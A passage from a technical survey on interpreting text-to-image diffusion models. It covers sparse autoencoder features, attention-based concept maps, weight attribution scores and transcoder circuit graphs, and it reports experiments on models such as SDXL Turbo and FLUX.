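Later papers propose other ways to measure distance in the latent space. Park and colleagues measured it through the bottleneck, although distance in the finished image would be more natural. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that this would require the Jacobian of the entire sampling loop, perhaps 100 passes through the denoiser, at every point along the path. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines such a metric for deterministic samplers and proposes one based on probability distributions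 for random samplers. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) argues that straight-line edits often work poorly because real data are unevenly distributed, and derives a metric for curved paths from an already trained model.

The bottleneck methods do not carry over directly to diffusion transformers, which have no bottleneck, and Park and colleagues left open whether ordinary distance is meaningful in a transformer's activations. The few channels in these models that have exceptionally large activations may offer a substitute. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) found that copying these channels from one prompt's run into another's transferred attributes selectively. Researchers have also shifted their search for directions to the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. *D-Scope* (2026) uses dictionary entries to steer diffusion transformers, and *CASL* (2026) uses labels to align such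 entries with named concepts.

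## Concepts as sparse features inside the denoiser

Searching for directions one at a time is suitable when researchers already know which concepts matter. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions at once and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders expect a denoiser to represent far more concepts than anyone would think to test, and probably more than its activations have dimensions.

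### More concepts than dimensions

The hypothesis that networks do this is called superposition. A layer with 1,280 numbers at each location can have at most 1,280 mutually perpendicular directions, but Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) point out in *One-Step is Enough* that it can have far more that are nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, one can choose at least exp(d·ε²/8) unit vectors so that no two have a dot product above ε. For d = 1,280 and ε = 0.3, this lower bound is about 1.8 million.

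The drawback is interference, meaning that adding the vector for one concept also moves the activation slightly along the vectors for others. The interference stays manageable if few concepts occur together. A picture of an old man on a beach involves a handful of concepts out of thousands, so few vectors can interfere.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret, since a neuron is one coordinate of the activation and responds to every concept whose vector has a component along it. Principal components have a different problem, since there can be no more of them than dimensions.

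Surkov and colleagues compared neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder features in SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. For each unit, they took ten pictures that activated it strongly and used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were to one another. In one block of the denoiser, the average similarity was 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features, 0.65 for neurons, 0.58 for principal components and 0.57 for random pictures. These results are consistent with superposition but don't prove it. In *ESSI*, a paper on finding features for named concepts, Baker (2026) considers it possible that the units are less mixed than people assume.

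### Decomposing an activation

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. For an activation h, the version that Surkov and colleagues used computes

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc · (h − b_pre) + b_act))

h′ = W_dec · s + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc produces a score for one feature, and b_pre and b_act are learned offsets. TopK keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the rest, and ReLU zeroes any negative scores that remain. The second line is the decoder, whose columns are the feature vectors, each of length 1. The reconstruction h′ is therefore a sum of at most k feature vectors plus an offset.

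Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the squared error ‖h − h′‖² small. With more features than dimensions, there are usually infinitely many ways to write h exactly, and the limit k rules out most of them. Some features may stop activating during training. To reactivate them, Surkov and colleagues add a second term, (1/32)·‖h − h′_aux‖², where h′_aux is a reconstruction from features that have stayed at zero for the last 10 million training examples. Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the scores.

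Here is an invented example with activations of three numbers and a dictionary of four features:

| Feature | Vector |
|---|---|
| Old | (1, 0, 0) |
| Glasses | (0, 1, 0) |
| Beach | (0, 0, 1) |
| Cartoon | (0.6, 0, −0.8) |

The first neuron rises with both "old" and "cartoon", so its value alone is ambiguous. Suppose the encoder's rows are the same four vectors, all offsets are zero, k = 2, and h = (3, 2, 0.1).

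1. The encoder's scores are 3 for "old", 2 for "glasses", 0.1 for "beach" and 0.6·3 − 0.8·0.1 = 1.72 for "cartoon".
2. TopK keeps "old" and "glasses".
3. The decoder returns 3·(1, 0, 0) + 2·(0, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 0), with a squared error of 0.01.

"Cartoon" scored 1.72 only because its vector overlaps with the one for "old", and TopK removed it. Without the glasses, h = (3, 0, 0.1). "Old" and "cartoon" then have the two largest scores, the decoder returns (4.03, 0, −1.38), and the error rises to 3.24. Training could correct this by lowering the offset for "cartoon" by 1.8. Its score would fall to −0.08, TopK would keep "old" and "beach", and the reconstruction would be exact. But "beach" would then be on the list with a strength of 0.1, mostly because TopK keeps two scores.

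### Four dictionaries for SDXL Turbo

The U-Net of SDXL Turbo takes in the prompt through 11 transformer blocks. Surkov and colleagues switched off each block in turn and chose the four that affected the pictures most. For each of the four, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the block's update (output minus input) at each location in a 16-by-16 grid. They collected 384 million of these update vectors per block from 1.5 million prompts. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 5,120 features, four times the length of the vectors, and the best dictionaries used k = 160. Because the same dictionary is used at every location, each feature has a map of where in the picture it is active.

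To turn a feature on, they added a multiple of its vector to the update at chosen locations. Features in an early block changed the picture's composition, those in a later block changed local details, and those in a still later block changed colour and texture. Features in the bottleneck block had only subtle effects. Schaerf had found the bottleneck to be among the most important layers of Stable Diffusion XL, but that experiment swapped all of a layer's activations at once, which is a much larger intervention.

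Surkov and colleagues then built a benchmark, RIEBench, to measure these effects. It generates two pictures from the same noise, using prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig with big eyes and a bunny with big eyes. A segmentation model marks the relevant region in each picture. The test ranks features by how much more active they are in one region than in the other, then transfers the top ones into the other picture's run. A good transfer brings that picture closer to the prompt the features came from without changing it more than necessary. Across nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 prompt pairs each, sparse features did better than neurons in all but one. The exception was object deletion, where the deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

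Steering is mainly a test here, of whether the features influence generation, although Surkov and colleagues also released an app for editing with them. The features came from one-step generation, yet they also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the ordinary Stable Diffusion XL. (Other dictionaries, such as TIDE, take the denoising step into account from the start.)

Such a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the feature. Classifier-free guidance combines two noise estimates, weighting the one from the run with the prompt by 1 + w and the one from the run without it by −w. If adding a feature shifts either estimate by δ, adding it to both runs shifts the combined estimate by (1 + w)δ − wδ = δ. Adding it only to the run with the prompt gives a shift of (1 + w)δ, and also subtracting it from the other run gives (1 + 2w)δ. At w = 4, these shifts are δ, 5δ and 9δ. Surkov and colleagues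 saw a tiger-texture feature disappear when they added it to both runs, even at twice the strength that worked otherwise.

### How features get names

Training produces numbered features without labels, so researchers usually interpret each one by looking at what activates it. For the composition block, Surkov and colleagues showed GPT-4o some images in which a feature was inactive, a series in which it was increasingly active, and the five that activated it most. They also gave it copies with the inactive regions masked, and asked it to describe the feature in a phrase of at most 15 words. The answers include "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Indoor plants and greenery", but also the more abstract "Concept of containment or organized enclosure".

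They also tested the names in the other direction. For each name, they found the 100 prompts closest to it in meaning, generated pictures from them, and checked whether the feature was active. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts. Where a feature was inactive, its name may be wrong or too broad, or the model may have failed to depict part of the prompt.

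GPT-4o's names for features in the other three blocks were unsatisfactory, and one reason seems to be that a feature's effect on the image can differ from what activates it. For most features in the block for local details, Surkov and colleagues could easily recognise what the most strongly activating images had in common, such as collars or buttons. But activating those features alone, with an empty prompt, produced abstract images that they could not relate to those objects. Some bottleneck features were consistently active on the lower right part of a face or along the left edge of the main object, which hardly anyone would have asked about as concepts.

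As with directions, a feature's name can also describe only some of the attributes the feature combines. If most of the pictures that activate a feature show old men with beards, researchers can choose between "old" and "beard" by checking whether the feature activates on young men with beards and on old women, or by adding it to an unrelated face and seeing what changes.

### Starting from the concept

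*CASL*, from January 2026, starts with the concept, so it does not have to name features afterwards. *CASL* argues that naming features works better for language models, where an activation belongs to a particular word, than for image models. A smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so it is unclear which sparse feature should be named "smile".

The method first trains a sparse autoencoder on bottleneck activations from the first half of the denoising loop, using separate models of faces, churches and dogs. In the main experiments, the autoencoder has 65,536 features and each activation has 512 numbers, although the appendix gives a ratio that implies 16,384 features. The method then trains a linear map, Δh = W·s + b, from the feature activations s to a change in the bottleneck. Training uses 1,000 images per concept and the same kind of CLIP objective as Kwon and colleagues,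 with phrases such as "young person". The method treats the features with the largest weights in W as aligned with the concept.

The paper says that it uses steering "solely as a causal probe", not as a way to edit images. But what the probe tests is slightly different from the feature. With a single feature i, the edit is

Δh = α · s_i · w_i

where α is the chosen strength and w_i is the i-th column of W. This w_i is not the feature's vector in the autoencoder's decoder. Training shaped it specifically to produce the concept. A successful edit therefore shows that w_i makes faces younger when added wherever feature i is active, and says less about what feature i contributes in the unedited model.

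To score the edits, *CASL* introduces the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR). Attribute classifiers score each picture before and after the edit, and the ratio is

EPR = average |change in the target attribute| / average |change in the other attributes|

If an edit changes the score for "young" by 3 and the other scores by 1.5 on average, the EPR is 2. With a classifier called ResNet18, *CASL* achieved the highest EPR for all five facial attributes in the main comparison, for example 4.47 for smiling against 3.36 for the next best method. The lead for "young" depends on which classifier does the scoring:

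| Classifier | *CASL* | Asyrp (Kwon and colleagues) | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.82 | 1.69 | 1.54 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| VGG16 | 1.65 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.33 |

Each comparison used 32 images, and the reported spreads are around 1, so none of these differences means much. The paper advises using EPR only to compare methods under one classifier. The EPR formula also takes absolute values, so an edit that makes people older scores as well for "young" as one that makes them younger by the same amount.

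*CASL* reports a more informative experiment on age, in which a linear classifier distinguished young faces from others using only the best-aligned features. Its accuracy was 65.5% with one feature and 85.5% with 16, compared with 50% for guessing. For smiling, the figures were 67.1% and 99.3%. So no single feature fully captures "young", even among features chosen for that purpose. Using more features made smiling easier to detect, but edits with more features had a lower EPR.

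Baker tried the *CASL* method on SDXL Turbo in November 2026, using the dictionaries of Surkov and colleagues and 20 kinds of object instead of facial attributes. Its EPR was between 0.51 and 0.64, so the target score changed less than the other scores on average. Competing ways of choosing features reached up to 2.64. Baker points out that both the model and the concepts were very different from the originals, and a thorough search over settings did not help. The method may well work for faces but not generalise.

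### Searching a dictionary with words

*D-Scope*, from September 2026, applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion transformers to control the generated image. Its 150 dictionaries cover five layers in each of two one-step generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, with three kinds of autoencoder and five ways of preparing the input for each layer. Each dictionary has 18,432 features for 1,152-dimensional activations.

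The method collects the 64 image patches that activate each feature most, at most one per picture. SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, turns each patch into a vector, and a weighted average of these vectors represents the feature in place of a name. When a user types "red dress", the method picks the feature whose average is closest to the text's vector. This often finds a feature for dresses instead of one for red. Subtracting the text vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" before searching helps isolate the colour.

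The test has 1,000 cases, with 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. The method adds the decoder vector of one feature inside the target region at every denoising step. The score is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between that region and the query. Subtracting the reference text raised the average score from 0.0218 to 0.0306 on SANA-Sprint and from 0.0179 to 0.0199 on Nitro. The subtraction did not reliably reduce unwanted changes outside the region.

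These scores are somewhat inflated because the evaluation used the highest-scoring strength for each case. It also used SigLIP 2 both to choose the features and to score the results, so any errors SigLIP 2 makes about a concept could affect both steps. A good score shows that changing a feature can make a region match a description more closely, but not that the model uses the feature that way without intervention.

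### What the reconstruction leaves out

A list of features describes the reconstruction h′, not h itself. The dictionaries of Surkov and colleagues accounted for 59 to 74% of the variance in the blocks' updates with k = 10, and 67 to 79% with k = 20. Replacing an update with its reconstruction changed the pictures slightly but visibly. For this reason, they intervene by adding feature vectors to the original activation, which preserves the part the reconstruction misses. This makes the edits cleaner but doesn't show what the missing part contributes.

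Nearly perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. One of the dictionaries in *D-Scope*, for an early layer of Nitro, accounted for 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. Just 0.5% of the features the researchers sampled from it activated in enough pictures to interpret. *D-Scope* reports that *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) found the same combination of high explained variance and many inactive features in FLUX, another large generator. In every comparison in *D-Scope*, starting the offset b_pre at the average activation increased the share of features in use. So the number of concepts a dictionary appears to contain depends partly on the training setup.

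### Different runs, different features

The most serious objection to treating features as the model's own concepts comes from research on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Autoencoders that used TopK varied more than those that used a sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the learned features are a useful way to break up the activation space, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

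The best reply so far is that features that change from run to run matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Removing a single unstable feature had little effect, but groups of unstable features reflected the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run.

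For example, one run might learn the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but no vector in the first pair closely matches one in the second. An activation of (1, 0) is an equal mixture of two features in the second dictionary but a single feature in the first. If that feature represents "old", the second dictionary has no single "old" feature, even though it contains the same information about age.

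This reply defends the claim that dictionaries capture real structure in the activations, but it does little to justify relying on individual unstable features, which are what people usually name and list. *D-Scope* trained each configuration only once, so its 150 dictionaries don't show how much features vary between runs. Anyone who bases an explanation on one feature of an image generator should therefore retrain the dictionary and check whether the feature reappears.

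### Comparisons with simpler steering

In language models, steering with features often works less well than steering with a plain difference between activations, though it should work at least as well if features are the right units. *D-Scope* cites AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, in which prompting and simple baselines outperformed the sparse-autoencoder methods. It also cites SAEBench, also on language models, in which better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results in practice.

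Part of the problem may be how people choose features. According to *D-Scope*, Arad and colleagues found that in language models the features that respond to a concept can differ from those that produce it, and that choosing features by their effect on the output improves steering. Surkov and colleagues got abstract pictures from "collar" and "button" features, which suggests that the two kinds of features can differ in image models too.

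Direct comparisons on image models give mixed results. On RIEBench, Surkov and colleagues found that sparse features did better, except on deletions, than a simple baseline that transfers the whole difference in activations between two runs. They still call that baseline highly effective, and their method approached it as they transferred more features. In *D-Scope*, the same kind of dense difference did better than any single feature, and the best dictionaries reached 78 to 86% of its gain, depending on the generator. But RIEBench transfers many features and chooses them using both runs, whereas *D-Scope* allows only one, chosen from text alone, and gives its dense baseline access to the target picture's activations.

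A sparse feature can still be useful for explanation if it steers less well than a dense difference vector. The dense difference between an old and a young face may steer very well because it contains everything that differs between the two, including glasses and hair. A single feature that achieves most of the effect is more specific. The comparison is more useful as a check on completeness, because the part of the effect that the feature fails to reproduce must come from something else in the activations.

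### A feature list for the old person

Suppose someone generates the old person with SDXL Turbo in a single step and applies the four dictionaries. With k = 10 at 256 locations in four blocks, there are up to 10,240 non-zero entries, and with k = 160 up to 163,840. To get a readable list, one has to restrict the entries to the face, average them over locations and keep the top few features. The list might then include features that activate most strongly on pictures of white hair, wrinkled skin and glasses.

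Such a list is more specific than a single age direction. It roughly shows which visual properties each block added and where, and it separates glasses from age if the dictionary does. One can also test each entry by subtracting the feature and regenerating the picture from the same noise. If the hair turns brown and the face still looks old, the white-hair feature was responsible for the hair but not for the age. Single features distinguished young faces poorly in *CASL*, so one would probably have to subtract several before the person looked young.

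A failed subtraction is harder to interpret. Baker tried to remove objects by suppressing their features in one block. He chose the strength so that, where possible, a classifier no longer detected the object in most of that block's activations. About a third of the finished pictures still showed the object. Later blocks and the prompt can restore an object suppressed in one block. Searching for a better strength by generating pictures improved removal. With this search, SAeUron, an earlier method by Cywiński and Deja, removed the object in 94% of cases. So if the person stays old after a subtraction, the feature may have been irrelevant, or the intervention may have been too weak or in the wrong place.

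The list also doesn't show why those features were active. The prompt didn't mention age, so the cause must involve the starting noise and whatever the model associates with "person", and finding it requires tracing the computation back through earlier blocks. Counting the old people in a thousand pictures is an easier way to find out how often the model draws them than counting how often the white-hair feature is active, and it doesn't depend on having named the feature correctly.

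## Concepts as parts of a computation: attention maps, component scores and circuits

Some researchers regard naming a feature, such as one for white hair, as only the start of an explanation. They also want to know what produced the feature and what it produces. Ideally, they want to find a circuit, a small set of components whose connections account for an attribute. Attention maps are an early attempt at this, but they only show where in a picture a word of the prompt acts. Later methods score how much each weight in the network contributes to a concept, or trace a feature back through earlier features.

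### Where a word acts

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned a U-Net's cross-attention weights into a heat map for each word of the prompt. Their method, DAAM, enlarges the weights to the size of the image, then adds them up over all layers, denoising steps and attention heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer). To get an outline, it keeps the pixels that reach a set share of the map's maximum, such as 40%.

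Tang and colleagues generated 200 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and outlined the objects by hand. They measured agreement between map and outline as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. With the 40% threshold, DAAM scored 58–65%. The best competitor without labelled training data scored 36–55%, and a network trained on labelled outlines scored 71–79%. People also rated the maps for verbs and adjectives as close to "good".

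The maps helped diagnose some errors. Prompts for two similar things, such as a giraffe and a zebra, produced both in 52% of cases, compared with 61% for dissimilar pairs, and the maps of the similar words overlapped about twice as much. The map for "rusty" in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" spread far beyond the shovel. When Tang and colleagues changed the adjective to "wooden" while holding the layout fixed, the shed turned wooden too. This result is better evidence than the map because it shows that the adjective affected the shed.

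A map alone is weaker evidence because it leaves out the word vectors that the layer multiplies by these weights. A word with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 adds 0.08, while a word with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 adds 0.4, but DAAM would highlight the first word. DAAM also treats all attention heads alike, whereas *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses scores for how strongly each head responds to a visual concept. DAAM remains a common baseline, and *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it to compare word maps step by step, but warns that attention maps are not ground-truth outlines of objects.

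For the old person, the more basic problem is that "a photo of a person" doesn't contain the word "old", so DAAM has no map for it. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, removed this restriction for diffusion transformers. In models such as Flux, the text vectors and the image patches both change from layer to layer, so adding a word to the prompt would change the picture. ConceptAttention runs extra words alongside the prompt instead. At each layer, the vector for an extra word such as "sky" attends to the image patches and to the other extra words, using the model's own weights for text. The image and the prompt ignore the extra words, so the picture stays the same. The map compares the attention layer's output for each patch with its output for each extra word:

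map = softmax(o_x · o_cᵀ)

Here o_x holds the outputs for the patches and o_c the outputs for the extra words. Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on photographs, which they compressed, mixed with noise and passed through Flux. On 4,276 photographs that mostly show a single object, ConceptAttention's maps overlapped hand-drawn outlines by 71%, compared with 65% for DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL and 60% for Flux's ordinary cross-attention. On photographs with several kinds of object, the overlap was 51% for ConceptAttention, 27% for cross-attention and 11% for DAAM.

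This method could produce a map for "old", though Helbling and colleagues tested it on objects, not properties like age. The map would depend on which other words "old" is compared with. If a patch of skin has a similarity of 2 to "old" and 1 to "young", the softmax gives "old" 0.73. If the only other word is "tree", with a similarity of −2, "old" gets 0.98 for the same patch. Because the extra words cannot affect the picture, the map shows that the patches resemble the model's representation of "old", but it does not by itself explain why the face became old.

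### Which weights add to a concept

One way to get at causes is to remove parts of the network and see whether the concept disappears. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, do this at the level of single weights. Let J(c, w) measure how strongly a network with weights w generates concept c. The score of weight w_i estimates how much J would fall if one set that weight to zero:

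score(w_i) = w_i · ∂J/∂w_i

This assumes that J changes linearly as the weight shrinks. The method is fast because one forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all weights. An earlier method by Shah and colleagues fitted a linear model to random removals, and needed 100,000 of them to examine one prediction of an image classifier.

The approximation ignores interactions between weights. Suppose J = w₁ · w₂, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. Each weight gets a score of 6, and removing either one lowers J by 6. Removing both also lowers J by 6, but adding their scores predicts a drop of 12. In practice, the errors seem tolerable for small random removals. Nguyen and colleagues made 1,000 such removals in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the predicted changes in J correlated well with the actual ones.

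To find weights that add to a concept, Nguyen and colleagues let J be the squared difference between the noise estimates for the concept's name and for an empty prompt. They set the highest-scoring weights, about 0.1% of the total, to zero and used a classifier to check 500 new pictures for each of ten kinds of object. The share of church pictures recognised as churches fell from 76.2% to 1.6%, and all ten target classes ended below 5%. They conclude that knowledge of a concept is stored in a small number of weights and that removing them leaves other concepts largely intact. The claim about other concepts is somewhat generous, since accuracy on the other classes fell by 3 to 14 percentage points.

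Other weights appear to suppress a concept. For these, J measured how well the model predicted the noise added to five real photographs of the object. Removing the weights with the most negative scores raised the share of recognisable cassette players from 7.2% to 27.6%, and of churches from 76.2% to 93.8%. An explanation that lists only what promotes a concept would omit these weights.

Successful edits like these are weak evidence that a concept is stored in the selected weights. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked an edited model with prompts optimised to bring the concept back, 40–48% of the attacks succeeded for churches and 46–56% for parachutes. They note that several other erasure methods did worse, but these rates suggest that much of what the model needs to draw a parachute survived the edit. They also cite Hase and colleagues, who found that one can change a fact stored in a language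 model by editing layers that had not seemed to store it.

Scores also don't show the order of events or which weights act on which others. A tenth of a percent of a U-Net's weights is still probably hundreds of thousands of numbers. For the old person, defining J by comparing the noise estimates for "an old person" and "a person" would find the weights that respond to the word "old", which may not be the ones that made the person old when the prompt didn't specify an age.

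### Replacing the network's hidden steps

A circuit includes the connections between a model's parts as well as the parts themselves. Some papers use the word more loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (Roy, 2025), for example, applies it to attention heads with specialised roles in a small, purpose-built model of faces. The stricter use comes from work on language models, where researchers draw a graph of features and calculate how much each contributes to the next.

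Sparse autoencoder features are hard to use for this purpose because an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately, lies between the features of one transformer block and those of the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that a feature is usually a combination of very many of the MLP's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it through all of them either produces an unmanageably large circuit or confuses what holds for one input with what holds in general. They replace the MLP with a transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input using a few active features.

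Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, brought this technique to diffusion transformers. Their main model is FLUX.1[schnell], which makes a picture in four denoising steps. Its first 19 blocks keep text and image in separate streams, each with its own MLP, and the streams exchange information only through a joint attention layer. Another 38 blocks then process both together. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each stream in the first 16 blocks, 32 in all:

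z = ReLU(W_enc · x′ + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, and x′ is the same input after a scaling and shift that depend on the denoising step. Each entry of z is the activation of one of 49,152 features, and the matching column of W_dec is the vector that feature adds to the output. Training penalises both the prediction error and the sum of the activations. Mazur and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders at three blocks and found that, with the same number of active features, the transcoders were as accurate or slightly more accurate.

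They are still approximations. With all 32 MLPs replaced, the finished pictures kept their composition but differed in fine detail, and the compressed pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals.

### Why the contributions add up

To explain why one feature was active, Mazur and colleagues fix the prompt, the noisy state and the denoising step, run the original model once, and build a replacement model with these changes:

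1. Each MLP becomes its transcoder plus a stored vector, the error that the transcoder makes on this input.
2. Each attention layer keeps the attention weights from the original run as fixed numbers.
3. Each normalisation layer divides by the same number as in the original run.

On this input, the replacement gives the same result as the original, apart from rounding. What remains, if one also holds fixed which features are active, is only addition and multiplication by constants. The target feature's preactivation h*, its score before the ReLU, is therefore a weighted sum of everything that came before it, plus a constant b. The weights come from the gradient g, which gives the rise in h* for each unit added to the stream at a given block and position. A source feature with activation z and output vector d contributes

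A = z · (g · d)

where g includes a fixed scaling that FLUX applies to each MLP's output. The other sources are the transcoder errors and the inputs to the first block, which are the embedded prompt and the embedded noisy picture. Their contributions are the dot products of their vectors with g.

For an invented example, let the target be an image feature for white hair. The stream has two numbers per position, g is (2, −1) for every source, and there are three sources:

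| Source | Vector added to the stream | Contribution to h* |
|---|---|---|
| Text feature "elderly", with activation 3 and output vector (0.8, −0.6) | (2.4, −1.8) | 4.8 + 1.8 = 6.6 |
| Noisy picture | (1, 3) | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Transcoder error | (0.5, 0.6) | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

The contributions add up to 6. If b = −2, then h* = 4, and the white-hair feature is active with a strength of 4. Adding the vectors first gives (3.9, 1.8), and 2 · 3.9 − 1.8 is also 6. Without the "elderly" feature, h* would be −2.6 and the white-hair feature would be off.

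That prediction is exact only for the replacement model. In the real model, removing a feature can also change the attention weights, the normalisation and which later features are active. The sum is exact partly because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders miss. In 51 graphs for image features, named or nameable features accounted for 46% of h* − b on average, errors for 30% and inputs for 12%, with the rest lost to thresholds and pruning. In 35 graphs for text features, features accounted for 84%. So a graph that starts from a visible property such as white hair explains about half of what activated that property's feature.

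### From one sum to a graph

A single sum gives the direct sources of the target. To find the sources of those sources, the method treats each one as a new target and runs another backward pass. There are too many sources to do this for all of them, so it runs at most 1,000 passes, on the features that seem to matter most. It ignores contributions below 0.001, ranks the remaining features by the strength of their paths to the target, and expands them 50 at a time. Features it never expands go into separate error nodes.

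The strength of a path is the product of the shares of absolute contributions along it. In the example, the absolute contributions add up to 8, so the "elderly" feature has a share of 6.6/8 = 0.825. If an earlier feature supplies half of the input to "elderly", its path to white hair has a strength of 0.825 · 0.5 ≈ 0.41. Because the shares use absolute values, features that suppress the target stay in the graph.

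At this stage a graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes, because the same feature is counted separately at each position. The method merges these copies, which leaves about 900 nodes. It then keeps the smallest set of features and inputs that covers 80% of the influence within each stream, and the connections that cover 98% of what remains. It keeps all error nodes. Building one graph takes about 40 minutes on one H100, a data-centre graphics card.

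The result is much smaller but still too large for a person to take in. The median graph for an image feature has 310 nodes and about 16,300 connections. Mazur and colleagues inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each graph and grouped similar features by hand.

They also tested whether the graphs predict what happens in the original model. For each of 86 graphs, they removed 30 influential features one at a time and measured how the other 29 changed. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. Ameisen and colleagues had reported 0.72 in a similar test on a language model. The graphs therefore rank the effects roughly correctly, but with many individual errors.

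### What the interventions found

Mazur and colleagues looked through roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs in an exploratory search. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded. Their cases illustrate what graphs can reveal, but not how often a randomly chosen graph would be informative.

The tests were more controlled. In ten experiments, annotators compared 4,099 pairs of original and altered pictures. They answered a fixed question without knowing which intervention had produced the altered picture. Three people labelled the pictures in five of the experiments, and one person did so in the other five. An intervention multiplies a feature's activation by a number α at every position and usually at every step.

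One experiment tested whether changing a model's features could turn dogs into cats in its pictures. The graph for a cat feature contained a text feature that responds to "dog" and suppresses cat features. Reversing this text feature alone produced a cat in none of 36 pictures, suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat in one, and doing both produced a cat in 13. The strengths of the interventions differed between conditions, so the results are evidence that the text feature matters but don't isolate its effect.

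Another example used the prompt "a baseball bat on a table". Suppressing features that respond to the words "baseball bat" often replaced the bat with a different object. When features that respond to related words, such as "batter" and "glove", were suppressed instead, the annotators saw a plain stick in 87.5% of pictures. A vision-language model given the same question reported a plain stick in only 37.5%, because it still classified many of the sticks as bats.

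In the most useful experiment, the model usually drew a red stop sign when prompted for a white one. In the graph for the image feature "red", the positive contributions from features that respond to "stop sign" outweighed the negative contributions from features for "white". We would want the same kind of explanation for the old person, since it traces an attribute that nobody asked for to an association with a word in the prompt.

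To test it, Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three text features from its graph. Suppressing four features may work better than suppressing one just because it is a larger intervention, so they also tried suppressing the red feature with three companions chosen by methods that need no graph. Each condition had eight prompts and 30 starting noises, and one annotator labelled the results.

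| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| With three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| With three that stand out against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| With three that are often active together with red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| With three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's companion features clearly did better than the red feature alone, though this also meant using more features. The difference in colour between them and the co-active features, 5.4 percentage points, was not statistically significant. Their main advantage was that they destroyed fewer objects, but this gap shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant when the vision-language model did the labelling. For a blue strawberry, the graph-based choice destroyed the object in all 30 pictures, presumably because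 red is part of how the model represents a strawberry.

The interventions used α = −80, which turns an activation of 2 into −160. A transcoder feature can never have a negative activation without intervention, so the test pushes the model into a state it would not otherwise reach. The attribution sum is more relevant to how much these features contributed to the original red sign.

Results on two other models favour the graphs more clearly. Mazur and colleagues trained new transcoders for FLUX.1[dev], which takes 50 steps, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 40, and used the vision-language model to label the pictures. Where the unaltered object was red, companion features chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 81.9% of cases on FLUX.1[dev], compared with 62.7% for co-active features, and destroyed 7.2% of objects, compared with 31.3%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium,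 the graph-chosen features produced the right colour in 65.7% of cases, compared with 41.4% for co-active features, but still destroyed a third of the objects.

Some graphs revealed a problem but not how to fix it. For the prompt "a room without a cat", the text stream contained features for emptiness, but amplifying them only raised the share of pictures without a cat from 8.75% to 12.5%. Mazur and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents the negation in its text stream but fails to pass it on to the image.

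### From the prompt to the picture

Each graph covers a single denoising step. For each of 20 target image features, Mazur and colleagues compared the graphs from different steps. Sources in the text stream accounted for 89.9% of the absolute contributions at the first of the four steps and 5.4% at the last, where the image stream accounted for the rest. Connections between the streams fell from 14.9% of all connections to 2.0%.

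The prompt still affects the final picture, however. By the last step, the noisy state already contains what the prompt contributed earlier, and the graph counts that as coming from the image. In an intervention that supports this reading, suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of 36 pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none.

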